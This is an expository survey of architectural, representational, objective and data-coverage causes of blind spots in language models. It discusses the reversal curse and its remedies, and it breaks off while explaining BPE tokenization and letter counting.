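# Architectural and representational causes of blind spots in broadly pretrained models

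## What a blind spot is and where in a model it can arise

Large language models are neural networks that take in text and predict how it continues. Before any specialised training, developers train them on a very large and varied body of text, which is called broad pretraining. The resulting models write working programs and solve hard mathematics problems, yet they fail at some tasks that a schoolchild would find easy. A blind spot is a class of inputs on which a model reliably fails even though it does well on tasks that people find as hard or harder. The term excludes isolated errors and failures caused by a fact missing from the training text, since a person who had never come across the fact would fail too.

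A model can have a blind spot for facts it learned in only one order. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a model whose training text contains the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", always with the name first. The model may correctly answer who Tereshkova was but fail to answer who the first woman in space was. When the sentence is in the prompt (the text a user supplies), GPT-4 reverses it correctly. So the model can do the logic, and the failure comes from what it stored during training.

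Letter counting is another example. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) recounts that even the largest language models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two Rs, when it contains three. Many newer models get this word right, but some still fail on small variations of the question. Letter counting is a blind spot because models do poorly on such simple tasks involving the surface form of language, yet excel at tasks that need a deep grasp of it, a contrast that *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) describes.

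Models can also miss information in the middle of their input. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on a question and a set of short documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models of that year generally did best when it was near the beginning or the end, and clearly worse when it was in the middle.

The comparison with people carries a lot of weight in the definition, and researchers have not always measured the human side. Berglund and colleagues leave open whether humans have some form of the reversal problem too. (Most people find the alphabet much harder to recite backwards.)

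### One sentence on its way through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Suppose the sentence about Tereshkova appears in the training text of one of these models.

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units in which a model receives text. A token is usually a piece of a word several letters long. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts the bare word "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". A capital letter, a leading space or a bracket can change the cut, and Rabe and colleagues count 22 different tokens in a short table of variants of the word. The network receives only a number for each token, its place in a fixed vocabulary. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the piece contains two Rs.

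Each number then maps to an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that training adjusts. Solar Open 2, an open model from July 2026, has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries each, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Any information about spelling has to enter these vectors through training, because the tokenizer's output doesn't contain the letters.

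The network also needs to know where each token stands. Unlike some older designs, a transformer does not work through the text one item after another, and *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) gives this as the reason for adding information about position. That addition is the positional encoding. In the simplest version, which Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, the starting vector at position $n$ is

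$$y_n = e(x_n) + p(n),$$

where $e(x_n)$ is the embedding of the token there and $p(n)$ depends only on the position. Many current models use rotary encoding instead. It rotates the vectors that the next step compares, by an angle that grows with position, so that the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens.

That next step is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at every position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, using three matrices of learned weights. To update position $n$ it multiplies the query at $n$ with the key at each position $m$. This gives a score $a_{nm}$, and the layer converts the scores into weights that add up to one and takes a weighted average of the values:

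$$b_{nm} = \frac{\exp a_{nm}}{\sum_{m' \le n} \exp a_{nm'}}, \qquad c_n = \sum_{m \le n} b_{nm} V y_m .$$

Here $V$ is the matrix that produces the values. A high score for the pair "space" and "Tereshkova" would mean that the model passes much of what is stored at the name to the last word.

The condition $m \le n$ in both sums is the causal mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. As Lee (2025) explains in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, the software adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, and the exponential turns that into a weight of zero. Without the mask, a network in training could copy the next word from the position where it stands. But the mask also means that information flows only forward, so the vectors at "Tereshkova" can never hold anything about space travel that comes from later in the sentence,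 whereas those at "space" can draw on everything up to that word.

The layer passes the result through a small network that treats each position separately, then adds it to the old vector. The path that carries a position's own signal past a layer unchanged is called a residual connection. Repeated averaging tends to make the vectors at different positions more alike (Lee compares it to stirring dollops of paint), and the residual connection slows this by adding each position's own signal back in. A rescaling step, layer normalisation, keeps the numbers in a workable range. Solar Open 2 repeats this procedure through 48 layers.

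After the last layer the network converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the text. The penalty, or next-token loss, for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \log p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

and the training procedure shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In the Tereshkova sentence, several terms of this sum reward the network for producing the description when the name is available. No term rewards it for producing the name from the description, since the name has already gone by.

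A trained model generates one output token per forward pass, which is one run of the input through all its layers. The software appends this token to the text and runs the model again. The model can therefore write out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought, and use them in later passes. Spelling a word out letter by letter, for example, helps because it adds the letters to the input as separate tokens.

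### Four possible causes

Failures can arise at several points along this path. One is representation, the form in which input reaches the network and in which the network encodes it internally. Developers already tune representation. Solar Open 2's tokenizer, for instance, splits numbers into single digits to help with arithmetic.

Architecture is the model's fixed structure, which consists of the layers, their depth, and which positions can pass information to which. It includes the causal mask and the residual connections. Positional encoding is harder to classify, since a vector added to the embedding is part of the representation, while a rotation inside attention seems closer to architecture. Either way, its effect combines with those of other components. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) finds that the mask, the residual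 connections and the positional encoding shift influence towards different positions, and that the final pattern depends on how these effects combine.

The training objective is what the network is trained to predict. It is separate from the architecture and the data. One could train the same layers on the same text to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides, instead of predicting the next word, and the weights would be different. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the failure on reversed facts partly to the choice of objective.

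Data coverage is whether the training data contain the cases, or the direction of a fact, that a task needs. Even in trillions of tokens, rare facts can easily appear in only one direction. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, under which a few items appear very often and most appear very rarely.

### Changing one thing at a time

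To tell these causes apart, researchers can change one, hold the others fixed, and see whether the failure disappears. Rabe and colleagues come close to this ideal. They trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order, with the same layers and objective, but gave one model in each pair embeddings that included the spelling of each token. This improved letter counting but did not improve backwards spelling at all, even though the embeddings now contained the letters. Representation therefore explains part of the models' difficulty with letters, but something else prevents them from spelling words backwards.

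Few experiments are this clean. In a model that works on single characters, the tokenizer can't be the cause, but the inputs are several times longer, so the model needs more computation for the same text and processes less of it on a fixed compute budget. Training a model to predict hidden words usually means removing the causal mask as well. Golovneva and colleagues' remedy, training on reversed text, could count as a change of data or of objective, because predicting the next word of a backwards sentence is much the same task as predicting the previous word of a normal one.

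Weaker kinds of evidence are easy to mistake for this test. By moving the key document, Liu and colleagues showed what triggers the failure, but not which part of the model produces it. Uzan and Pinter found that counting accuracy is only weakly related to how a word splits into tokens. That is informative, but every model they compared works on tokens, so the result cannot settle what would happen if a model received letters directly.

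The test can also show that the architecture is not the cause of a blind spot. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families a string of characters and asked for the one just before or just after a given character. In theory, the two directions should be equally hard for a transformer, but the pretrained models were consistently better at "after". Further training on the task closed the gap in the cases where theory guarantees that the skill carries over to longer strings. The gap therefore came from pretraining, and the architecture was capable of both directions.

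More than one cause can pass the test for the same failure, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured how strongly each input position influences the last one in networks with random weights, and found that the middle had the least influence even before training. (Influence is not accuracy, so this does not show that the architecture alone makes models miss answers.) *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) changed only the training data, adding questions whose answers lay in short segments of long texts, and this largely fixed one model's trouble with using information in the middle. Both findings can be right, since the architecture may favour the two ends, with ordinary text doing little to correct this and specially made text doing a lot.

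When a failure persists after more training, it matters whether the task is expressible and whether it is learnable. A task is expressible if some setting of the weights solves it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) draws the same contrast, between a loss landscape too rugged for training to find adequate weights and a model for which no adequate weights exist. More data cannot help if no such weights exist.

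The standard illustration is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Flipping any single digit flips the answer, so a network that overlooks one digit does no better than chance. Some weight settings let a transformer with layer normalisation solve the task, but in practice training does not find them. Kövér and colleagues argue that these settings are such a tiny fraction of all possible ones that a random starting point will almost certainly miss them. The same kind of network reliably learns to decide whether ones outnumber zeros, where a single digit rarely changes the answer. This is a case of inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to settle on one solution among the many that fit the data. Here the bias favours functions whose output changes little when one digit changes.

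### What this has to do with Go

Go programs that play far better than any human lose to a simple strategy in which the opponent surrounds and captures a cyclic group, a connected chain of the program's stones that forms a large ring. These programs learned the game largely through self-play, meaning games against copies of themselves. One explanation, self-play narrowness, is that they fail on such positions because self-play rarely produces them. This suggests broader training data as a remedy. But language models are trained on about the broadest data anyone has assembled, and they have blind spots too. This raises the question of how much their blind spots weaken the self-play-narrowness explanation.

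Whether language models' failures count against the self-play explanation depends on what causes them. A Go network receives the board as a grid of points, with no tokenizer and normally no causal mask, so failures caused by either tell us very little about Go. Failures of data coverage would support the self-play explanation, because they would show that even a huge and varied training set can leave out the cases that matter. A failure would count against the explanation if it persisted when the data contained the right cases and came from something both kinds of network share, such as limited depth or a bias towards certain solutions. There is some evidence of such failures in language models. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining strengthened some abilities of the models they tested but did not remove the architecture's basic limits on longer inputs. Only experiments on Go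 networks can show whether their failure with the ring of stones comes from a comparable limit.

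## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

Questions about real people are a weak test of whether a model can reverse what it has learned, because text about real people often gives the same fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues therefore used fictitious people. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions, paired them at random, and produced sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty of the facts always gave the name first and thirty others always gave the description first, each in 30 different wordings. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model a little further on this small set of sentences.

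The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could recall the facts almost only in the order it had seen them in training. When the description had come first, it gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. When the name had come first, it gave the right description for a name 50% of the time, a lower score partly because a long description is harder to match word for word. When the questions reversed the training order, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

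A model could score zero and still have partly learned the reversed fact, if the correct name became more likely without becoming the most likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the dataset. They found no significant difference across four model sizes, with three training runs each.

They also tried to fix the failure. Training on extra wordings of each fact did not help in the reverse direction, although earlier work had found that extra wordings help models generalise. Adding 30 facts that appeared in both orders, which might have shown the model that such facts are reversible, did not help either. A larger dataset of 40,000 sentences, other training settings and a different model, Llama-7b, gave the same result. In a separate experiment, they replaced the descriptions with instructions. Models trained on lines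 that gave the question before the answer got over 80% of the held-out questions right, while models trained on lines that gave the answer first got less than 7% right, which is roughly chance.

As with GPT-4, the failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. After three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 reversed such facts almost perfectly. The smallest model did worst, at 96.7%.

### Celebrities and their parents

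To test for the effect outside the laboratory, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for 33% of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name.

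The two percentages are not fully comparable. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. The reverse test was lenient, however, since GPT-4 had ten tries per parent, to allow for siblings, and needed only one correct answer. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which would lower the reverse score for a reason unrelated to the reversal curse. Llama-1 base models had no such training and showed the same kind of gap. But Berglund and colleagues did not know what the models' training text contained, so they treat this test as only suggestive.

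The 33% is not a reliable estimate for the largest systems of 2026. More training text covers more facts in both orders. A model that writes out a chain of thought could also list likely celebrities and recall each one's mother, which would raise its score even if its weights did not store the reversed facts. The failure persists in the controlled tests of 2026, which used small open models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on facts in one direction with the ordinary next-token objective, and the model stayed near 0% on the reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found the same with Llama-3.2-1B.

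### Why training stores one direction

As the Tereshkova example showed, when a name comes before its description in the training text, no term of the next-token loss rewards the model for producing the name from the description. This only partly explains the reversal curse, because training often improves predictions that no term rewards directly. For example, a model that has seen a fact in several wordings can usually handle a new wording too. A full explanation must also cover why this generalisation does not extend to the reverse direction.

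To explain the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would make sense, but the update depends only on how well the model predicts B from A. They also cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's outputs. Examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples in the opposite order.

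Ma and colleagues make the idea precise with a transformer of one layer. Take two married couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan. The model reads a person and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband of", and has to output a person. Ma and colleagues fix the attention so that both tokens count equally. Everything the model learns then sits in one table of weights $W$, and the score of a candidate answer $y$ to a question about person $s$ and relation $r$ is

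$$\text{score}(y \mid s, r) = \tfrac12\left(W_{y,s} + W_{y,r}\right).$$

The analysis assumes that the embedding of "wife of" is exactly the negative of the embedding of "husband of". A question about a wife therefore subtracts the "husband of" column, while a question about a husband adds it. This idealises a known pattern in word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The assumption makes the task easier for the model because it builds in the knowledge that the two relations are inverses.

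Suppose the training data contain only the husbands: Alice's is Bob, and Carol's is Dan. Ma and colleagues rely on an earlier result about where gradient descent, the usual training procedure, ends up in such a model. The weights keep growing, but their proportions settle. They settle on the smallest table, by a measure called the nuclear norm, that lets every correct answer beat its rivals by a fixed margin. Two couples are few enough to solve by hand, and scaled to whole numbers the table is:

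| Answer | Input: Alice | Input: Carol | Input: Bob | Input: Dan | "husband of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Carol** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Bob** | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Dan** | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For "Alice" and "husband of", Bob scores ½(7 + 2) = 4.5 and everyone else scores −1.5. The forward facts sit in the lower left block, which has wives as inputs and husbands as answers. Answering "Who is Bob's wife?" requires the upper block under Bob and Dan, which has husbands as inputs and wives as answers. That block is all zeros because no training example had Bob or Dan in the input. The relation column, with its sign flipped, gives Alice and Carol a score of 1 each and Bob and Dan a score of −1. So the model separates wives from husbands, but the correct answer, Alice, ties with Carol. Ma and colleagues prove that this happens for any number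 of couples from two upwards, provided the problem has a single best solution.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar, earlier proof by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who followed the training of a one-layer model whose weights all start at zero. Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B without a matching increase in the weight from B to A, which Zhu and colleagues call weight asymmetry. The probability of predicting B from A approaches one, while the probability of predicting A from B never rises above chance.

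Zhu and colleagues' proof lets training adjust each entry of the table $W$ freely, while Ma and colleagues' proof treats $W$ as the product of two smaller matrices, as in an actual transformer. A change in one of these matrices shifts many entries of $W$ at once, so training examples about one thing can fill in entries about another. The proof of weight asymmetry therefore explains why forward facts alone are not enough, but it does not show that every dataset without reversed facts must fail.

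Neither argument depends on left-to-right order. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues, without experiments, that the next-token loss treats a body of text and its reversed copy alike. If so, a model trained only on reversed text should have a reversal curse in the opposite direction.

### Training on reversed text

If the model fails because it hasn't been trained to predict A from B, the direct remedy is to add that training. Golovneva and colleagues show the model every training text twice, once as written and once reversed, and leave the architecture and loss function unchanged. How the text is reversed matters a great deal. Reversing word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". The alternatives are to keep names intact while reversing everything around them, or to cut the text into random segments of up to $k$ tokens and reverse only the order of the segments.

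The first test used pairs of made-up names built from code words. The training data contained every fact forwards and half of them backwards, and the test asked for the other half backwards. Models trained the standard way scored zero, even though their training data included many examples of the rule that each fact also holds in reverse.

| Training | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
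|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word-by-word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Random segments, up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random segments, up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on reversed text works when that text contains the answer in the form the model must produce. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. Dividing the text into random segments and reversing their order, while leaving the words within each segment in order, raised accuracy from 0% to 99% at recovering a name from a description, and from 4% to 70% at recovering a description from a name. When only the names were kept intact, accuracy at recovering descriptions was just 6%, because the descriptions were still scrambled.

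An experiment with invented biographies shows how closely a model's recall depends on the order of its training text. Each biography began with a person's full name, followed by details such as the date of birth. After training on reversed text with names kept intact, the model could recover the full name 99% of the time from all six details, but 0% of the time from the date of birth alone. In the reversed text, the name comes after all the other details, so the model had learned to predict it from the whole set.

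The gains shrink in realistic pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, with the text either all forwards or half forwards and half reversed. When the models were asked to name a given parent's celebrity child, training on reversed text raised first-try accuracy from 0.9% to 3.6%, and accuracy within ten tries from 3.9% to 10.4%. These small models also do badly on the forward questions, so direction alone doesn't explain the low scores. The model with the best reverse scores averaged 47.6 on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4 for the model trained the ordinary way, but it had seen only half as much distinct text.

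According to Golovneva and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a second language model to split each sentence into meaningful chunks, then shuffle or reverse the chunks. This happens during fine-tuning, so the method only covers facts in the fine-tuning data.

Both methods leave the causal mask and the layers unchanged, so the architecture can store a fact in both directions. Standard training omits the reverse direction.

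### Hiding words instead of predicting the next one

A different remedy leaves the text in its normal order and changes what the model has to predict. The probability of a pair of items factorises in two ways:

$$p(A, B) = p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B).$$

A perfect model of one factorisation would also contain the other, but left-to-right training covers only $p(B \mid A)$. Kitouni and colleagues (2024) call the general problem the factorization curse. Jeon and colleagues report that in Kitouni and colleagues' controlled tests, models trained to fill in randomly hidden words were less affected.

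*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* provided early evidence that the training objective plays a role. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on reversed questions where Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in more than their objective, so this comparison can't isolate the objective's effect. The paper's new fine-tuning method, BICO, provides better evidence because it raised Llama's own score by about 70 percentage points, although it also changes how attention works.

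Coda-Forno and colleagues come closer to a clean test. One of their methods keeps the causal mask and next-token prediction, and changes only the layout of the training examples. Each example starts with a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence. If the blank covers the name, the model reads the description before it has to produce the name. This raised Gemma-3 4B's score from near zero to 45.0% on the invented celebrities and to 16.7% on a set of nonsense words. However, the method was tested on the instruction-trained version of Gemma and compared with the base version, so the layout was not the only difference. BERT-Large, an older model without a causal mask that learns to fill in hidden words, scored 86.4% and 60.2%. It also differs from Gemma in size and pretraining, so these scores don't show that its lead comes from seeing both sides of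 the sentence.

In their most informative experiment, they kept hiding words as in the remedies, but never the source, which is the item that comes first in the training sentence and that the reversed question asks for. Reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test, even for BERT-style models, which still had access to both sides of every sentence. Access to both sides is therefore not enough, and the model must also practise predicting the source. Even this was not enough for BERT-style models, because on the simplest dataset only hiding both the source and the target worked reliably. That may be why Golovneva and colleagues can cite an earlier study in which BERT-like models did not escape the curse.

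Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether both directions rely on a single stored fact. They compared the model's internal state just before it answers the forward question with its state just before it answers the reverse one. The two states were far apart, in some cases as far apart as those for unrelated facts. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell whether the difference between two states came from a fact and its reverse or from two separate facts. For the Gemma method, the classifier could not tell these cases apart. This suggests that training had stored a separate entry for each direction. However, the distances are averages over only 20 facts, and the classifier can detect only linear patterns, so the entries could still be linked in a more complicated way.

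Masked diffusion models extend the hidden-word idea to generating text. They start with every position blank and fill in the blanks over several passes. They have no causal mask and are trained on sentences with a random share of the words hidden. Several studies report that these models are much less prone to the reversal curse, and usually attribute this to learning from context on both sides.

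Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in that explanation. Hiding the first word of "A is B" teaches the model to recover A when B stands to its right. The reversed question has B on the left. Something has to connect the two cases, and they locate it in the way attention handles position. In a one-layer model, the support that token B at position $j$ gives to the answer A at position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij}\, Y_{A,B}.$$

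Here $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored weight for how strongly B suggests A, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. With rotary and other relative encodings, position affects only $\alpha_{ij}$. Training on one word order raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same weight for the other word order as long as it still attends to B.

The experiment used pairs of letters, such as d and D, with the lower-case letter always first in training. In sequences of ten positions, a one-layer diffusion model recovered the lower-case letter 99.3% of the time in the trained order and 43.1% in the reversed order. A comparable next-token model scored 99.8% and 0.0%. When only the diffusion model's positional encoding was changed, reverse accuracy dropped to 11.5% with learned vectors that depend on absolute position and rose to 99.8% with ALiBi, which adds a distance-based term to the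 attention score. So the diffusion objective makes the transfer possible, and the positional encoding largely determines its extent.

The shared weight $Y_{A,B}$ is compatible with the two separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found. It is used for two word orders of the same prediction, from B to A, while the prediction from A to B uses a different weight, $Y_{B,A}$. Both studies are consistent with the idea that each direction of a fact needs its own training signal.

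The letter test also leaves out relations, so a model passes it by linking d with D in any context. With real facts, the same linking could cause errors, such as answering that Bob's child is Alice after learning that Alice's child is Bob. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't cover how a model learns which relations are inverses of each other.

### Reversal without any reversed facts

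Every remedy so far trains the model to predict A from B. Ma and colleagues claim to do without this training. They add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge and which contain no information about who is married to whom.

The two couples show why this could work. For each block of the weight table, take the weight of a matching pair minus the weight of a mismatched pair. In the block of forward facts, for instance, this is Bob's weight for Alice minus Dan's. Dividing by the size of that difference and listing wives before husbands, with answers as rows and inputs as columns, training on husbands alone gives

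$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper right entry is the reverse direction. Identity sentences require each person to point to themselves, which puts ones on the diagonal:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No training example fixes the missing entry, so it is determined by training's preference for a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be low when the rows are multiples of one another. Here it falls from about 2.24 with 0 in the gap to its minimum of exactly 2 with 1 in the gap, so minimizing it fills in the reverse facts. In the full model, other constraints also affect the entry, but Ma and colleagues prove that the correct wife still scores higher than the alternatives. If training adjusted each entry freely, as in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, it would tend to keep the sum of squares small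 instead, which is smallest when the missing entry is zero.

The proof assumes that "husband of" and "wife of" have opposite embeddings, with the identity relation halfway between them. It therefore applies to a model that already represents the two relations as inverses.

The plain version failed with a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples, and sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not teach it to reverse the facts. It tended to learn a shortcut instead, and in about 60% of cases answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy on "The wife of Bob is?" rose from zero to nearly 50% when the training data included a reworded version, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each forward fact. Results were similar on a parent-child version of the task.

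This is a real gain, but the reworded sentence is not as empty as "Alice is Alice". It gives the model practice at producing Alice as an answer to a question about a wife, with "Alice's husband" standing in for Bob. Only the step from that phrase to Bob's name remains for the model to make. The result also depends on weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training. Accuracy was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45, and the main experiments used the best of these. (Some dependence is what the theory predicts, since weight decay favours a small nuclear norm.)

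Name length made an even larger difference. When Ma and colleagues replaced the names with single-token numbers, accuracy reached nearly 100%. With three-token names, it fell to 10%. In the one-layer theory, each person has one embedding, and the method does worse the further the real input departs from that.

### One embedding per person

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, centre their explanation on this departure. They trained standard transformers with a causal mask on a simplified language in which each person and each relation has its own single embedding. The training data included every fact in both directions for one large group of people, but each fact in only one direction for a second group. They then tested the models on the missing directions for the second group.

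Wang and Sun's models did well, with mean reciprocal ranks from 0.81 to 0.98. This measure gives 1 point when the model ranks the correct answer first, ½ when it ranks it second, ⅓ when third, and so on, then averages over the questions. Scores were generally higher when the first group was larger. Wang and Sun trained for 3 million steps and chose the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions themselves, which inflates the scores somewhat. Even so, a standard architecture with an ordinary training objective had learned a rule of reversal and applied it to facts it had seen in only one direction.

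Then they gave each person a two-token name, like a first and last name, with ten people sharing each token. Accuracy dropped to 0.0% at every depth they tried. With the same number of people, the version with one embedding per person had scored about 0.95. The facts and the architecture were essentially the same, so the failure comes from how the input represents people and what the model has to do with that input.

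One of two reasons Wang and Sun suggest for the reversal curse is that a transformer has no built-in link between its representation of a person when it reads their name and its representation of the same person when it predicts their name. The first forms in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers. If the two don't match, the network treats "Tom's wife is Mary" and "Mary's husband is Tom" as facts about different people.

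The other reason is interference between similar names. Let $a$ and $b$ be the internal vectors for two people, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the patterns of activity that their names produce one step earlier. After an update with step size $\eta$ on the loss $L$, the vector for the first person changes by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^\top\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

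The first term is the change that lowers the loss for this person. The second is a side effect of the other person's update, and it grows with the overlap $\alpha^\top\beta$. When two people share a surname, training on either one therefore interferes with the facts stored about the other.

To test the first idea, Wang and Sun changed the model to predict the internal vector of the answer instead of the tokens of its name, a design based on Yann LeCun's proposed joint-embedding predictive architecture. This made reversal possible, but performance fell as the model got deeper or as more people shared each name. With 20 people per name, the deeper models scored close to zero. Wider layers helped only a little. A memory layer that gives each distinct name almost its own set of weights helped a lot, even though it had about as many effective weights as the wider layers. The memory layer did not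 help in an otherwise standard transformer. These results support the idea that the mismatch between reading and predicting is the main obstacle and interference is a second one.

Both fixes rely on information that a model would have to infer from ordinary text. Wang and Sun gave the network the position in the input where a person's representation is complete, and the memory layer is built on the assumption that every name belongs to exactly one person. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the underlying problem remains unsolved.

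*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) traces the failure to a bias in how models recall facts, according to Ma and colleagues' summary.

Wang and Sun's success with one embedding per person seems at odds with a result from Coda-Forno and colleagues, whose simplest dataset has 1,000 entities and 20 relations. The training data contained all but 200 of the 40,000 possible statements, so a next-token model saw almost every fact in both directions, yet it scored near zero on the missing statements. Wang and Sun used more entities, no random filler tokens around the facts, and very long training, any of which could explain the difference. Until someone varies these one at a time, it's unclear how robust Wang and Sun's result is.

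### Is reversed text a minor fix?

Wang and Sun argue that reversed text and hidden-word training sidestep the reversal curse, because the two directions still don't form one piece of knowledge. Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence of separate entries supports them. If they are right, the success of reversed text doesn't show that the curse is a shallow problem caused only by missing training examples.

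Storing each direction of a fact as a separate entry may be good enough for someone who only wants correct answers, but practising reversal on some facts does not seem to help a model reverse others. Golovneva and colleagues took a model that had already read a trillion tokens of reversed text and taught it new facts about invented people, again with reversed copies. It recovered the names 78% of the time, while a model with ordinary pretraining and the same amount of computation scored 85% after the same fine-tuning. Reversed text covers only the facts that someone reverses, and it takes up half of the training budget.

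This makes the curse partly a failure of data coverage. The failure is fairly deep, because the model doesn't infer the missing fact even when it follows trivially from one it has stored. Insofar as coverage is the cause, the curse mildly supports the explanation that the Go programs failed because self-play covered too narrow a range of positions.

But Wang and Sun's comparison shows that the same data can produce success or failure depending on the form of the input. If their explanation is right, much of what keeps language models from reversing facts is the need to assemble names from several tokens, which has no counterpart on a Go board.

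## Letter counting and the units in which text is read

Splitting names into several tokens makes it harder for models to reverse facts about people. Tokens also hide the letters inside them, which is the usual explanation for why language models miscount the Rs in "strawberry". Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SUBTOKENTEST*, trace such failures to tokenization, but other researchers have tested that explanation and rejected it.

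Most large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) describe in *STOCHASTOK*. BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters and a body of sample text. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into single characters and applies the merges in the order it found them.

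Suppose the sample text contains "berry" five times, "bed" four times, "ferry" three times and "dry" twice. The first four merges are:

| Merge | Times the pair occurs | berry | ferry | bed | dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | b e r r y | f e r r y | b e d | d r y |
| r + y | 10 | b e r ry | f e r ry | b e d | d ry |
| b + e | 9 | be r ry | f e r ry | be d | d ry |
| r + ry | 8 | be rry | f e rry | be d | d ry |
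| be + rry | 5 | berry | f e rry | be d | d ry |

"Berry" and "ferry" differ by one letter, but after four merges they have no token in common. The same happens at full scale. Sims and colleagues note that GPT-4o receives "book" as token 3092 and "cook" as token 171691, and these numbers don't show that the words rhyme.

Tokenizers merge character sequences that frequently occur together, so token boundaries often don't match the meaningful parts of a word. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning*, gives the example of "misgovern", which is split into "mis", "g" and "overn". "Government", "governance" and "governor" are each a single token in GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, so a model has to learn from their use in text that they are related.

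### A table of counts would be enough

The three tokens that GPT-4 receives for the bare word "strawberry" ("str", "aw" and "berry") contain one, zero and two Rs, which makes three. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, states the general rule. If a text consists of the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the number of times the letter $a$ occurs in it is

$$\#_a(z_1 z_2 \cdots z_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \#_a(z_i).$$

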